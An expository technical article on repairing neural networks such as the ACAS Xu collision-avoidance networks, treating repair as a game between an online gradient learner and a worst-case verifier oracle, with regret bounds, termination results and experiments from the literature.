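# No-regret online learning for robust training with counterexample oracles

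## Repairing a network as a game against worst-case inputs

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it satisfies a stated property for every input in some region while still performing well at its original task. It is used in applications such as aircraft control, where good test results are not enough and engineers want a mathematical guarantee. A region contains infinitely many inputs, so the property imposes infinitely many constraints, and training cannot go through them one by one. One family of methods treats repair as a repeated game. In each round, one player chooses a network and the other chooses an input on which that network does badly. If the problem is convex and one of the players updates its choices with a suitable online learning algorithm, the average of the networks comes close to satisfying all the constraints together. Repairing deep networks is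 not a convex problem, which causes much of the difficulty in the subject.

### The repair problem

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is a standard test case. Its neural version consists of 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It computes a score for each of five actions, which are "clear of conflict" (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system advises the action with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, which apply max(0, z) to a weighted sum z of their inputs.

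*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) sets out ten properties for these networks. The second, φ₂, will serve as the example. It covers a distant, slow intruder, at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster. In that situation, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the highest of the five scores, which would rate keeping course as the worst option.

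Write θ for all the weights and biases of the network, x for an input and y₁, …, y₅ for the scores, with y₁ belonging to "clear of conflict". A violation function for φ₂ is then

g(θ, x) = y₁ − max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅),

which is positive exactly when "clear of conflict" scores above every alternative. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, use the opposite sign and call the result a satisfaction function. (Their printed formula takes the maximum over all five scores, y₁ included, which no network could ever violate; the comparison has to be with the other four.) With X for the input region, the repair problem reads

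minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≤ 0 for every x in X.

The performance loss J can be the ordinary training loss or the distance between the new and old parameters. Problems with one constraint for each member of an infinite set belong to robust optimisation, a field that grew out of planning with uncertain data. The constraints can also be written as a single constraint that the maximum of g(θ, x) over X be at most zero. A neural network verifier checks this constraint for a fixed θ.

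Iterative methods usually satisfy the constraints only approximately. A network is ε-feasible if g(θ, x) ≤ ε for every x in X. For φ₂, "clear of conflict" may then still score worst on some inputs, but by no more than ε. To handle the objective J, Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014), in *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning*, use the standard method of replacing it with one more constraint, J(θ) ≤ t, and finding the smallest workable t by binary search.

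φ₂ is a useful benchmark and a poor example of a real hazard. Katz and colleagues checked it on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than "clear of conflict" and found violations in 35. They add that this later turned out to be acceptable behaviour, since the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Boetius and colleagues, who count 34 violating networks, repair all of them as a test of method.

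### Oracles and the tools that play them

The algorithms in this theory call oracles, which are subroutines that can be used without regard to how they work inside. Four oracles matter here.

A worst-case oracle, called a pessimization oracle in the optimisation literature, returns an input in X with the largest violation g(θ, x) for the current network. The closest existing tool is a complete verifier run to the end. A ReLU network is linear once each neuron is fixed as on or off, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, computes bounds for each, and discards those whose bounds rule out a violation. To find the worst input, it has to keep searching after it has found a bad one. Boetius and colleagues modified a verifier called ERAN to do this. If the largest violation is zero or less, the search has also proved the property.

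An early-exit oracle is a complete verifier that stops at the first violating input. It still proves the property when no violation exists, but the input it returns may violate the property only slightly. Most available verifiers work this way, and the field's yearly contest gives their developers no reason to change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring rule that awards ten points each for a proof and a valid counterexample, whatever the size of the violation. The verifier α,β-CROWN came first among thirteen tools. ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks, with about two minutes allowed per instance; in 2017 Reluplex averaged 39 minutes per network on the 35 networks where it refuted φ₂. Large networks remain a problem for any such tool, because Katz and colleagues proved that deciding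 whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete.

A falsifier searches for violating inputs, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist. The usual falsifier is a gradient attack, which starts from a random input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that increases g, projecting it back into X whenever it leaves. Gradient attacks are fast but can miss many violations. Boetius and colleagues tried one with ten random starts on ACAS Xu networks known to violate φ₂, and it generally found no violation.

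The fourth oracle, the training oracle, is used by the other player. It takes a weighted combination of losses and returns a network whose combined loss is close to the lowest possible. In practice, this oracle is an ordinary training run with stochastic gradient descent or a variant such as Adam. A solver can guarantee a near-best answer for a linear model with a convex loss, but nobody can guarantee one for a deep network, so it has to be assumed. The assumption can visibly fail, as it did when some of the repairs that Boetius and colleagues attempted broke down because training could not remove the counterexamples already found.

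### The accumulate-and-retrain loop

Most repair algorithms work with these tools in a simple way. The loop trains a network, asks a verifier for a violating input, adds that input to a list, and retrains so that the network satisfies g(θ, x) ≤ 0 at every input on the list. It stops when the verifier finds no violation. Each retraining step solves a version of the repair problem with finitely many constraints. It follows that the final network is optimal as well as safe: it minimises J under only some of the constraints and turns out to satisfy all of them, so no network that satisfies all of them can do better. (If training finds only a local minimum, the same argument shows that the final network is a local minimum of the full problem.)

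Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop stops for some simple models, provided that the verifier is a worst-case oracle. Suppose first that g is linear in x and that X is a closed, bounded region with flat sides. This covers linear regression, linear support vector machines and deep networks without nonlinearities. A linear function on such a region reaches its maximum at a corner, so every counterexample is a corner. There are finitely many corners, so the oracle eventually returns one that is already on the list. The current network satisfies the constraint there, so the largest violation is at most zero and the loop stops.

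The second positive result concerns a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron on a box-shaped region. The neuron's output is monotone in each coordinate of its input, so one can move any worst input to a corner of the box, one coordinate at a time, without reducing the violation. The corner argument then applies again, as long as the oracle returns a corner whenever several inputs tie for worst. With five coordinates, the box has 32 corners, so the loop ends within 33 steps.

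Two counterexamples mark the limits. In the first, X is the whole real line and the violation function, with a single parameter θ, is

g(θ, x) = 1 − max(0, θ − x) − max(0, −θ),

while J(θ) = max(0, −θ) penalises negative values. Training starts at some θ ≥ 0. The worst inputs are all those with x ≥ θ, and the oracle returns one of them. To remove it without going negative, training must raise θ to at least x + 1, and then the oracle answers with a still larger x. Both sequences run off to infinity, although θ = −1 satisfies every constraint. Boetius and colleagues built small ReLU networks that show the same behaviour.

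The second counterexample needs neither a network nor an unbounded region. Let X be the interval from 0 to 1, with g(θ, x) = x − θ and J(θ) = |θ|, so that the right answer is θ = 1. A worst-case oracle returns x = 1, and a single retraining then gives the right answer. An early-exit oracle may instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and in general 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) at step N. Each is a valid counterexample when it is returned, and retraining moves θ just far enough to remove it. θ therefore converges to 1/2, and the loop never ends. Arbitrary counterexamples do not guarantee termination, even for a linear model. In their experiments, though, Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of endless runs with either kind of verifier.

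These results do not cover the case of most practical interest, a real network with a bounded input region and a worst-case oracle. φ₂ is an example, because each ACAS Xu network has a bounded input domain. The corner argument fails because the worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and moves when the parameters change. The runaway construction fails because inputs cannot diverge in a bounded region. Boetius and colleagues left this case open.

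The question of termination still seems to be open in late 2026. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 results in stating that repair by fine-tuning gives up any guarantee of termination. The paper's own method terminates for controllers that divide the input space into finitely many cells and assign one action to each, though it may return "unknown". *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) comes closer to the open case, with a result for a learned function that certifies the stability of a dynamical system. The verifier checks a grid of N points and requires a safety margin large enough to cover the gaps between them. If the learner can always satisfy every stored point with that margin, the loop ends after at most N additions to the list. Preciado proves this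 for an idealised learner, but not for the one used in the experiments. The paper also describes how a loop can stall if training aims for a smaller margin than the verifier requires. The training loss can then fall to zero, so the parameters stop moving while the verifier keeps rejecting.

A weaker form of termination is easy to prove on a bounded region. Suppose the loop stops once the largest violation is at most ε, and that g changes by at most L per unit of distance in x for every network the loop visits. Every stored input has g ≤ 0 under the current network, so a new input with a violation above ε must lie more than ε/L away from all of them. A bounded region can hold only finitely many points spaced this far apart. The argument assumes that retraining always succeeds and that L does not grow during the loop, and the number of points that fit can be exponential in the input dimension.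 Ben-Tal and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier cutting-plane method for robust optimisation because its running time can be exponential in the dimension. The number of rounds in their own method does not depend directly on the dimension, because they replace the growing list with a game.

### The game and the meaning of regret

In the game, a trainer chooses θ, an adversary chooses x, and the trainer loses g(θ, x). The game is zero-sum because the adversary gains whatever the trainer loses. If the network with parameters θ satisfies the property, the trainer never loses anything, whichever x the adversary chooses. A best response is the optimal choice against the other player's current choice, so a worst-case oracle computes the adversary's best response.

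If each player responds only to the other's last move, they may never reach a solution. Suppose g(θ, x) = θx, with θ between −1 and 1 and x equal to either −1 or 1. Only θ = 0 satisfies both constraints. If θ = 1, the adversary plays x = 1. The trainer's best response is θ = −1, so the adversary switches to x = −1, and the trainer goes back to θ = 1. This cycle repeats forever, and the trainer's loss is 1 in every round. The accumulate-and-retrain loop avoids the cycle by keeping both inputs, while online learning does so by taking small steps.

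In online learning a player chooses a point θₜ from a set K in each round t and only then sees that round's loss function ℓₜ. The player's regret after T rounds is

R(T) = [ℓ₁(θ₁) + … + ℓ_T(θ_T)] − min over θ in K of [ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓ_T(θ)],

the total loss minus that of the best single choice in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if R(T)/T tends to zero as T grows. The trainer who jumps between 1 and −1 has a total loss of T, while θ = 0 would have cost nothing, so the regret is 1 per round and never shrinks.

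Online gradient descent is the simplest no-regret algorithm for convex losses. After each round the player takes a step of size η against the gradient of the loss just revealed and, if the step leads out of K, moves to the nearest point of K:

θₜ₊₁ = Π[θₜ − η∇ℓₜ(θₜ)],

where Π stands for that projection. Let G be a bound on the length of the gradients and D the diameter of K, which must be convex. Martin Zinkevich showed in 2003 that with η = D/(G√T) the regret is at most GD√T. Ben-Tal and colleagues state the bound for a player who maximises concave rewards, which is the same result with the signs reversed.

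The proof is short. Compare the player with any fixed point u in K. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point of that set, so expanding the square gives

‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − u‖² − 2η∇ℓₜ(θₜ)·(θₜ − u) + η²G².

Because ℓₜ is convex, ℓₜ(θₜ) − ℓₜ(u) is at most ∇ℓₜ(θₜ)·(θₜ − u). So whenever the player does worse than u, the step brings θ closer to u, apart from an error of η²G² in the squared distance. The distance to u starts at no more than D and cannot fall below zero, so the player cannot do much worse than u for long. Adding up the rounds gives a regret of at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, and the chosen η makes this equal to GD√T.

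Regret per round is then at most GD/√T, which falls to ε when T reaches G²D²/ε². Halving ε takes four times as many rounds. In the example above, D = 2 and G = 1, so after 10,000 rounds the regret is at most 200, or 0.02 per round, compared with 1 per round for the trainer who jumps.

No-regret guarantees hold even when an opponent who has seen every earlier move chooses the losses, so they hold against a worst-case oracle. If one player has low regret and the other plays best responses, the average of the rounds is close to feasible, under convexity assumptions that depend on which player learns online. The online learner can be the trainer, with a verifier giving the best responses, or the adversary, which adjusts an input or a set of constraint weights in small steps while a solver retrains the network.

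### Where the method comes from

Serge Plotkin, David Shmoys and Éva Tardos published an early version of the scheme in 1995 for packing and covering problems, which are special kinds of linear programs. Their algorithm puts a weight on each constraint and calls a subroutine that only has to satisfy the weighted sum of the constraints, which is much easier than satisfying them all. It then raises the weights of the constraints the answer violates most, calls the subroutine again, and finally averages the answers.

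Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire reached a similar update from learning theory later in the 1990s. Their player keeps a weight on each of m options and, after every round, multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), so options with high losses lose weight relative to the others. The regret grows like √(T log m), which stays small even when m is very large. Freund and Schapire showed that repeated play with this rule finds near-optimal strategies in zero-sum games, and used this to give a new proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. They also linked the rule to boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one by putting more weight on the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong.

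In a 2012 survey, Sanjeev Arora, Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale presented these algorithms and many others as cases of a single "multiplicative weights" method. Ben-Tal, Hazan and their colleagues place their own work in this line and credit Plotkin, Shmoys and Tardos with its origin. Ben-Tal's group had to adapt the method for robust optimisation, because an algorithm cannot store a separate weight for each of infinitely many constraints. In the simpler of the group's two methods, the adversary keeps one current point for each uncertain constraint and moves it by online gradient steps towards greater violation. After each move, a solver for the ordinary, non-robust problem finds a new solution.

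## When the learner updates online and the verifier returns the worst input

In the method of Ben-Tal and colleagues, the adversary learns online and a solver responds. One can also swap the roles, so that the trainer takes small gradient steps and a verifier returns the worst input for each network. This version places no conditions on how the violation depends on the input, which is an advantage with neural networks, but it requires the violation to be convex in the parameters. That requirement rules out training a whole deep network but still allows changes to a single layer.

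### The algorithm and its guarantee

The trainer chooses parameters from a set K that is convex, closed and bounded, for example all weight vectors within some distance of the original ones. D is the diameter of K. For every input x, the violation g(θ, x) must be convex in θ, and its gradient with respect to θ must have length at most G. The run starts from some θ₁ in K, and each round t has three steps:

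1. The worst-case oracle takes θₜ and returns an input xₜ with the largest violation in X.
2. The trainer computes ∇g(θₜ, xₜ), the gradient with respect to the parameters, holding xₜ fixed.
3. The trainer moves to θₜ₊₁ = Π[θₜ − η∇g(θₜ, xₜ)], where η = D/(G√T) and Π is the projection onto K.

After T rounds, the trainer returns the averaged iterate θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θ_T)/T. If g has a kink at θₜ, the trainer can replace the gradient with a subgradient, which is the slope of any linear function that touches g at θₜ and never lies above it. Unlike the accumulate-and-retrain loop, the algorithm keeps no list of counterexamples and never retrains to convergence.

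If K contains a θ* that satisfies the property on all of X, then the averaged iterate violates no constraint by more than GD/√T.

To prove it, take any input x in X. Because g is convex in θ, its value at an average of parameter vectors is at most the average of its values (Jensen's inequality):

g(θ̄, x) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ g(θₜ, x).

In round t the oracle returned the worst input for θₜ, so x cannot do more damage there than xₜ did:

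(1/T) Σₜ g(θₜ, x) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ g(θₜ, xₜ).

The right-hand side is now the trainer's average loss in the game, where the loss function of round t is ℓₜ(θ) = g(θ, xₜ). Online gradient descent has a regret of at most GD√T on such losses, so the trainer does almost as well as any fixed choice, including θ*:

(1/T) Σₜ g(θₜ, xₜ) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ g(θ*, xₜ) + GD/√T.

Since θ* satisfies the property everywhere, every term g(θ*, xₜ) is zero or negative, which leaves

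g(θ̄, x) ≤ GD/√T.

The input x was arbitrary, so the bound holds on all of X.

The proof uses convexity in θ twice, once to apply Jensen's inequality and once in the regret bound, where it lets a gradient at θₜ limit how much better θ* could have done. The proof uses no property of g as a function of x. The violation can have many local maxima or be discontinuous in x, and X can be disconnected. These features make the oracle's search harder but don't affect the number of rounds.

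Elad Hazan's textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), gives a regret bound that doesn't require fixing T in advance. With a step size of D/(G√t) in round t, the regret is at most 1.5GD√T for every T, so the trainer can stop at any time, though the bound is 50% larger than the one for a fixed T.

There is a second way to see the algorithm. Let F(θ) be the largest violation of the network θ over all inputs in X. For any other parameters u,

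F(u) ≥ g(u, xₜ) ≥ F(θₜ) + ∇g(θₜ, xₜ)·(u − θₜ),

so the gradient at the worst input is a subgradient of F. The trainer is therefore running projected subgradient descent on the worst-case violation. Sébastien Bubeck's monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) gives the standard result for this method: F(θ̄) exceeds the minimum of F over K by at most GR/√T, where R is the radius of a ball around θ₁ that contains K, and the step is R/(G√T). So even if no network in K satisfies the property, θ̄ comes close to the smallest worst-case violation available. If K is a ball around the original weights and training starts from those weights, R is half of D and the bound halves too. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) makes the connection in the other direction, by deriving averaged gradient descent on a general convex function from a game between an online learner and a best-responding opponent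 with zero regret.

### What the recorded violations prove

Let V be the average of the violations that the oracle reports during the run,

V = (1/T) Σₜ g(θₜ, xₜ).

The first two inequalities in the proof show that the averaged iterate θ̄ violates no constraint by more than V. They do not involve G or D, and they do not assume that a feasible network exists. The verifier's log therefore gives a bound on the violation of θ̄ that is often tighter than GD/√T.

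If V is greater than GD/√T, repair within K is impossible. By the regret bound, every θ in K has an average violation of at least V − GD/√T on the recorded inputs x₁, …, x_T. This lower bound is positive, so every network in K breaks the property on at least one of those inputs. The proof does not cover networks outside K, and enlarging K increases D, which raises the threshold V must exceed.

A small V does not prove that an exact repair exists. The smallest achievable worst-case violation may be slightly above zero, and then θ̄ can be ε-feasible even though no network in K is feasible.

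The smallest violation in the log cannot exceed V, so the network θₜ with that violation meets the theorem's bound without any averaging. If the oracle ever reports a violation of zero or less, the current network satisfies the property on all of X and the trainer can stop.

Averaging can still be much better than picking the best iterate. Take the game g(θ, x) = xθ again, but let x be anything between −1 and 1. The solution is still θ = 0. Start at θ₁ = 1 with a step of 0.4. When θ is positive, the worst input is x = 1 and the step lowers θ by 0.4. When θ is negative, the worst input is x = −1 and the step raises θ by 0.4. The iterates are

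1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, …

and they alternate between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. (Subgradient descent, as Bubeck notes, is not a descent method in the strict sense, because a step need not reduce the objective.) No iterate ever has a worst-case violation below 0.2. Over an even number T ≥ 4 of rounds, however, the later values cancel in pairs and only 1 + 0.6 remains of the sum, so the average is 1.6/T. It is 0.4 after four rounds and 0.016 after 100.

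Here D = 2 and G = 1, so for T = 25 the theorem gives a step size of 0.4 and bounds the violation by 0.4. The log gives V = 0.248, but the averaged iterate violates its worst constraint by 0.072. V overstates the violation because it adds up errors of 0.2 regardless of sign, while averaging the iterates cancels them.

### Inexact and early-exit oracles

The verifier can return an input that is only approximately the worst. If the violation at each xₜ is within δ of the largest violation for θₜ, the inequality that compares x with xₜ gains a term δ, the rest of the proof is unchanged, and the final bound becomes GD/√T + δ. If the error varies from round to round, its average replaces δ. A complete verifier can stop as soon as its upper bound on the violation is within δ of the largest violation it has found. The relaxed oracle also covers discontinuous functions, which may have no exact maximum.

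An early-exit oracle has no such δ, so the averaging argument fails. Suppose the trainer again starts at θ₁ = 1 with a step of 0.4 in the game g(θ, x) = xθ, and the oracle returns x = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Each is a counterexample because θ stays positive. The iterates 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, … approach 0.6. The recorded violations shrink towards zero, so V does too, and the trainer's regret stays within the theoretical bound. But the averaged iterate stays above 0.6, so it violates the constraint at x = 1 by more than 0.6 however long the run lasts. The smaller steps prescribed for longer runs make this violation larger, because θ then hardly moves from its starting point.

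The proof of infeasibility does not require xₜ to be the worst input, so it holds for any inputs from X, including those found by a gradient attack. If the average violation on these inputs exceeds GD/√T, no network in K satisfies the property. A falsifier can therefore help prove that a repair is impossible. Guaranteeing success from arbitrary counterexamples requires a different argument.

### Changing only the last layer

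The violation of a deep network is not convex in all its weights together, so the theorem does not cover ordinary training. It does cover a network in which every layer but the last is frozen. Let h(x) be the output of the frozen layers, so that the scores are y = Wh(x) + b, and suppose that the property is a linear inequality a·y ≤ c. Then

g = a·(Wh(x) + b) − c,

which for any fixed x is an affine function of W and b (linear plus a constant), however complicated h may be. If the property consists of several inequalities that must all hold, g is the largest of several affine functions. That is still convex, and the oracle returns the worst inequality along with the worst input. "Label 3 must score higher than every other label" is a property of this kind.

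The gradient with respect to W is the matrix a h(x)ᵀ and the gradient with respect to b is a, so if h(x) always has length at most H, one can take G = ‖a‖√(1 + H²). An ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons feeding five outputs, so the trainer would adjust 255 of its roughly 13,300 parameters. Hazan's textbook also proves a much faster rate, with regret per round of order (log T)/T, but only for losses with a minimum amount of curvature, and affine functions have none.

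The property φ₂ does not fit this form because it joins its inequalities with "or", requiring "clear of conflict" to score below at least one of the four other actions. Its violation function y₁ − max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) is the minimum of four affine functions, so it is concave in W and b. Averaging two repaired networks can therefore produce one that violates φ₂. Suppose that at the same input, one repaired network gives the scores (1, 1.2, 0, 0, 0) and another gives (1, 0, 1.2, 0, 0). Both satisfy φ₂ there, but averaging their last layers gives (1, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0), which violates it by 0.4.

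Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, met the same obstacle with another ACAS Xu property, φ₈, which permits either of two advisories. At each input, they required whichever of the two the original network preferred. For φ₂, the same approach compares y₁ only with the alternative that the original network scored highest at x. The new violation function is affine in the last layer. It may jump where the preferred alternative changes, but the theorem allows that. A network that meets this stricter property also meets φ₂, but the stricter property may be impossible to satisfy even when φ₂ can be satisfied.

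The game also avoids the products of unknowns that arise when a solver handles the last layer and all inputs at once. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) formulates last-layer repair this way, so its constraints contain products of the weight change and the features h. Because both are unknown, the problem is no longer linear, and the paper handles this with lower and upper bounds. In the game, the oracle searches over x with the weights fixed, and the trainer updates the weights with x fixed.

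### Changing one inner layer

In an ordinary ReLU network, the weights of an inner layer determine both which neurons are on for a given input and what those neurons compute. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a small one-input network whose output is a straight line on each of three intervals. Raising one weight from 1 to 2 changes the line on the last interval and also moves the start of that interval from 1 to 0.5. Because the boundary moves, the way the output at a fixed input depends on the weight can change abruptly, and convexity is lost.

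Their solution is a decoupled network, which holds two copies of the weights. The "activation channel" keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The "value channel" computes the output. Each of its neurons passes on its input if the matching neuron in the activation channel is on, and gives zero otherwise. While the copies are equal, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. Repair then changes a single layer of the value channel.

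For a fixed input x, the network's output is affine in the weights of the edited value layer. The activation channel does not change, so the same neurons stay on. The earlier value layers do not change either, so the edited layer receives a fixed vector and its output is affine in its weights. Every later layer applies a fixed affine map, which keeps the output affine. The averaging theorem therefore applies to any single value layer, provided that the property is a set of linear inequalities. It doesn't extend to two layers at once, because their weights would multiply each other. The same argument works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because the value channel uses the tangent line at the point that the activation channel computes.

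Repairing an inner layer can make the network's output jump. An ordinary ReLU neuron switches on when its input crosses zero, so its output never jumps. A neuron in an edited value channel may switch when its own input is far from zero, and the network's output can then jump at that point. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore check such boundary points from both sides, and a verifier in the game would have to do the same. Last-layer repair doesn't cause these jumps and returns an ordinary network.

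Sotoudeh and Thakur do not need online learning. Editing the value channel leaves the linear regions of the network unchanged, and within each region the output is linear in x, so they only need to impose the property at the corners of the regions. This gives finitely many linear constraints, and a single linear program finds the smallest change to the layer that satisfies them or proves that none exists. Boetius and colleagues take a similar shortcut for linear regression models in a database index. Each model has one input, so the worst input is always an end of an interval, and a quadratic program with two constraints per property gives the optimal repair. With the tighter of two error limits, 72% of the models met their specification after repair, compared with 58% and 30% for two counterexample-guided tools.

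When someone can list the corners, this method is better than the game because its answer is exact and it needs no rounds. Listing them is difficult because, for networks the size of ACAS Xu, existing methods can compute the regions only on one- or two-dimensional slices of the input space, while φ₈ covers a five-dimensional region. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations and repaired all of them in 21.2 seconds by changing the last layer. The repair broke none of 5,466 test inputs that the network had handled correctly. Of 5,466 counterexamples outside the repaired slices, it fixed 5,176 and left 290. Fine-tuning by gradient descent broke 650 of the correct inputs and had not finished after more than an hour.

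The 290 remaining violations show that slices are not enough. Complete verifiers can search the whole five-dimensional box, and the game uses only their answers. It can therefore, in principle, give a guarantee for all of φ₈'s region, which the linear program cannot. This guarantee is weaker than an exact repair because it allows a tolerance of ε.

Both approaches need a repair to exist within the chosen layer, and there may not be one. On the ten slices, only the last layer could be repaired. In another experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur tried to correct the image classifier SqueezeNet on 752 difficult photographs by changing one of ten layers at a time. They found a repair in seven layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on one.

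### One theorem for both assignments of roles

Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2016), in *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization*, give a theorem that covers either player as the online learner. There are m violation functions g₁, …, g_m, and in each round the adversary chooses a separate input xᵢₜ for each of them. Three numbers summarise a run:

- V is the largest, over the m constraints, of the average recorded violation of gᵢ.
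- A is the adversary's regret per round. It measures how much higher the average violation of some constraint would have been if the adversary had played the best fixed input throughout.
- B is the trainer's regret per round, where the loss in round t is the largest of the m violations gᵢ(θ, xᵢₜ).

The theorem splits the tolerance ε into τε and (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1, and gives two certificates. If A ≤ τε and V ≤ (1 − τ)ε, the averaged iterate is ε-feasible. If B ≤ (1 − τ)ε and V > (1 − τ)ε, no feasible θ exists. When both regrets are small enough, one of the certificates applies, whatever V is.

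Because gᵢ is convex in θ, θ̄ violates it at any x by at most the iterates' average violation there. That average is at most V + A by the definition of A, and V + A is at most ε. For the infeasibility certificate, suppose that some θ* were feasible. Its loss would be at most zero in every round, so the trainer's average loss would be at most B. V never exceeds that average loss, so V would be at most (1 − τ)ε, which contradicts the assumption.

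A worst-case oracle makes A zero or negative, and an oracle within δ of the worst input keeps A at or below δ. The trainer then only has to make B small, and the theorem reduces to the result proved above. If a solver retrains the network against each move of an online adversary, it keeps V low and the adversary has to make A small. Both players can also learn online without an oracle. They cannot both play best responses in the same round, since each would have to see the other's move first.

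Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan assume throughout that each gᵢ is concave in the input. An adversary that learns by gradient steps on the input needs this assumption for its regret bound. A neural network's violation is generally not concave in the input, so the variants with such an adversary lose their guarantee. The variant with an online trainer and a worst-case oracle keeps its guarantee because the proof doesn't use concavity.

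The certificates concern only feasibility. To minimise an objective J as well, Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan use the same binary search over t as Ben-Tal and colleagues, with the limit J(θ) ≤ t built into K. If J is the distance from the original weights, K is a ball and the search is for the smallest ball that contains a repair. An older first-order method, CoMirror, handles the objective and constraints in a single run, but Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan did not know whether it works with an approximate oracle. *First-order Methods for Variational Inequality Problems with Semi-Infinite Constraints* (2026) treats problems whose objective is itself a min-max problem, and also proves optimality and feasibility for averaged iterates. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) finds online methods appealing in general because they replace slow oracle calls with fast gradient updates.

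### The portfolio experiments

Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan compared four approaches on a portfolio problem. An investor divides money among n assets and wants high expected return and low risk, but knows both only approximately. The expected return of each asset lies in an interval. The risk depends on m common factors, and the matrix that links assets to factors varies within an ellipsoid of at most 15 dimensions. The investor seeks the portfolio with the best worst-case outcome over these possible returns and matrices.

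The data were synthetic. For each instance, the program drew 90 random samples of factor returns, estimated the model by linear regression, and set the size of the uncertainty from the estimation errors at a 95% level. The number of assets ranged from 100 to 700 in steps of 100, and m took seven values between 3 and 25. Five instances of each combination gave 245 problems, all solved to a tolerance of 0.002. The table gives averages over all of them.

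| Approach | Trainer's move | Adversary's move | Rounds | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both online | gradient step | gradient step | 961 | 0.015 |
| Trainer online, worst-case oracle | gradient step | worst case | 1,009 | 0.013 |
| Adversary online, solver retrains | full solution for the current case | gradient step | 3.7 | 4.841 |
| Accumulate and retrain | full solution for all stored cases | worst case | 2.0 | 4.875 |

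The approaches with a full solver needed very few rounds, far fewer than their worst-case bounds suggest, but each round took over 300 times as long as a round of the gradient-based approaches. Multiplying the averages gives rough totals of 10 to 18 seconds for all four approaches. With few assets, the solver-based approaches were much faster. From 400 assets upwards, both gradient-based approaches were faster than the one in which a solver answers an online adversary. At 600 and 700 assets they were about as fast as accumulate-and-retrain, and at 700 the online trainer with a worst-case oracle was faster than either solver-based approach. Adding factors slowed the solvers but barely affected the gradient methods, so the gradient methods were clearly faster on problems with at least 400 assets and 20 or more factors.

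The fully online approach was slightly slower than the version with the oracle, although Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan had expected it to be the fastest because it avoids solving an eigenvalue problem at each oracle call. In so few dimensions, finding the worst case took less time than choosing a good step size for the adversary. All the gradient-based runs chose their steps by numerical line search rather than using the fixed steps for which the bounds are proved.

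The timings do not carry over to network repair, because a different step is slow. In the portfolio problem, the solver is slow, while the worst-case oracle is fast enough that a thousand calls take only seconds. For a neural network, a gradient step on one layer takes almost no time, but a single call to a complete verifier can take minutes.

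## When the adversary updates online and a solver retrains

In the simpler algorithm of Ben-Tal and colleagues, the adversary takes gradient steps and a solver responds, so it needs no calls to a complete verifier. But the violation must be concave in whatever the adversary controls, and it is rarely concave in a network's inputs. A second, randomised algorithm was meant to relax this condition, but Pokutta and Xu showed in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) that its published guarantee is false.

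### The gradient algorithm

Let θ be the decision and x ∈ X the uncertain parameter, which for a network is the input. There are m violation functions g₁, …, g_m, and the adversary keeps a separate point xᵢ for each. Every gᵢ must be convex in θ and concave in x, and the decision set and X must both be convex. The adversary is now the online player, so D is the diameter of X and G bounds the norm of the gradient of gᵢ with respect to x.

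For a tolerance ε, the algorithm runs for T = G²D²/ε² rounds (rounded up) with a step size of η = D/(G√T). Round t has two steps:

1. For each constraint, the adversary moves its point uphill to xᵢₜ = Π[xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + η∇gᵢ(θₜ₋₁, xᵢ,ₜ₋₁)], where Π is the projection onto X.
2. The solver takes these m points and returns a decision θₜ with gᵢ(θₜ, xᵢₜ) ≤ ε for every i. If no decision brings all m violations to zero or below, it may report this instead, and the run stops.

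If the algorithm runs to the end, it returns the averaged iterate θ̄. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that θ̄ violates no constraint by more than 2ε, and that a report of infeasibility is always correct.

The second claim is immediate. A decision that satisfied the constraints on all of X would also satisfy them at the m current points, so if none exists for those points, none exists at all. For the first claim, take any constraint i and any x in X. The adversary's regret is at most GD√T, so

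(1/T) Σₜ gᵢ(θₜ, x) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ gᵢ(θₜ, xᵢₜ) + GD/√T.

The solver kept every term of the sum on the right at or below ε, and the choice of T makes GD/√T at most ε, so the right-hand side is at most 2ε. Because gᵢ is convex in θ, gᵢ(θ̄, x) is no larger than the left-hand side, which completes the proof. Half of the 2ε comes from the solver's tolerance and half from the adversary's regret, so an exact solver would halve the bound.

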